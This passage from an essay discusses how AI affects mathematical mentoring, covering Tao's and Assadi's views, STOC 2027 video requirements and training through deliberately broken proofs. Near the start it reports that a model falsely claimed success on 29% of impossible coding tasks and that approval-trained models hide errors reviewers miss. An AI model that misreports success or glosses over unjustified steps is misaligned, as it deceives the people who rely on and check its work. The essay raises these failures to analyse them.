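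They also warn that AI systems may make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. Training on human approval makes this worse, because the errors that survive tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Mentors have learned to read proofs from people's mistakes, such as testing a claim only on whole numbers, so their experience may be a poor guide to a machine's argument. A machine may also write smoothly past a step it can't justify, where a mentee would stop.

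A false lemma cannot be proved, and some AI models have handled impossible requests badly. According to Bowkis and colleagues, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, falsely reported success in 29% of samples on impossible coding tasks. So it is safer to ask for a proof in Lean or a counterexample small enough to check by hand.

### What a supplied proof takes away

Many mathematicians worry that people who get their proofs from a machine will skip the work that would have taught them something. In a paper written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often marks a place where the author had trouble. Tao calls this "natural friction" and thinks it is one of the main ways a field passes on knowledge that nobody has put into words. AI polishing may remove it along with the typos, leaving a proof that is easy to read but hard to learn from. Tao reproduces a page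 from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he covered with frustrated notes when he was much younger. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. He wants quite tight limits on AI in the training of young mathematicians.

Sepehr Assadi, who supervises students in theoretical computer science at the University of Waterloo, has written similar rules. *AI Policy* (Assadi, 2026) forbids using AI on practice problems. Students must also write out routine calculations themselves. Assadi concedes that this wastes their time nine times out of ten, but believes that the tenth time they will hit an obstacle they would otherwise have missed, and learn enough from it to justify all ten attempts.

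The failed proof about natural latents fits this description, since its mistake was in a standard approximation that looked routine. But the same case supports using machines, because Lean would have rejected the step until somebody justified it. A program that checks a mentee's own proof creates stuck points, whereas one that writes the proof removes them, and a blanket rule for or against AI would treat the two alike.

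Assadi's "nine times out of ten" is one supervisor's impression, and Tao's essay is also an argument from experience. Sinha and Kapur's comparisons offer some measured support, though only by analogy. A mentee who gets the proof immediately is a bit like a student who hears the explanation first. Such students did about as well on procedures and somewhat worse on concepts, which would be a drawback in a field where much of the difficulty is conceptual. The analogy is loose because those students still had to solve problems after the explanation, while a mentee given a proof may do nothing further with it.

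The comparisons were about the order of the two activities, which suggests a compromise. The mentee could first spend a few minutes writing down the line they are stuck on, why they believe it, and a case in which it might fail, and then ask an AI system for the proof. The mentor needs the mentee's reason for believing the line to tell a hidden assumption from wishful thinking, and the AI system's proof does not contain it.

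Assadi also requires students to keep every prompt and reply from each project, mainly to document how they used AI. A mentor could read the same log to see where a student first asked for help. In some ways this would be better than a weekly meeting, because people forget within a few days what confused them.

### Apprentices with finished theorems

Beginners in theoretical computer science used to practise on simple open problems, and could often publish the solutions. Assadi thinks publishing them may no longer be possible, because an AI system can solve such a problem quickly or may already have done so. The problems are still just as useful for practice. Alignment fellowships could face the same difficulty. A small original theorem was always a modest result for ten weeks' work, and it is now also weaker evidence of the fellow's understanding.

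STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has this problem on a larger scale. Its 2027 programme committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools have made it much easier to solve an important open problem without understanding it, its area or the reasons for studying it. The committee worried about talks whose speakers couldn't answer basic questions, and expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions.

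The committee limited each author to five submissions and required a video for every paper. In the video, at least one author explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. The committee allows everyone, including reviewers, to use AI. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should be 20 to 30 minutes long, and AI may help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The committee calls all of these rules experiments.

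Tao proposes a similar test for publication. Authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it, even if a computer has verified the proof. Assadi quotes this rule and applies a version of it in group meetings, where students who present an AI-generated idea must be able to reproduce the whole argument without the AI's text.

Giving a talk can reveal some of the places where a theorist would have got stuck without a supplied proof, since speakers often hesitate at steps they don't understand. A recorded video is a weaker test because the author can rehearse a fluent explanation and re-record it if it goes badly. In a live talk, a mentor can interrupt and ask for an example that isn't in the paper.

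*Hostages* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematics, lists "How should a PhD thesis in mathematics be supervised?" as an exercise. One modest answer is to keep using failed proofs, but create them deliberately. The mentor takes a theorem that an AI has proved, removes an assumption so that the theorem becomes false, and asks the mentee to find the line where the proof fails. This is easier than getting stuck on a new problem and probably teaches less, because the mentee knows in advance that something is wrong, but the mentee still has to explain why that line needs the assumption.
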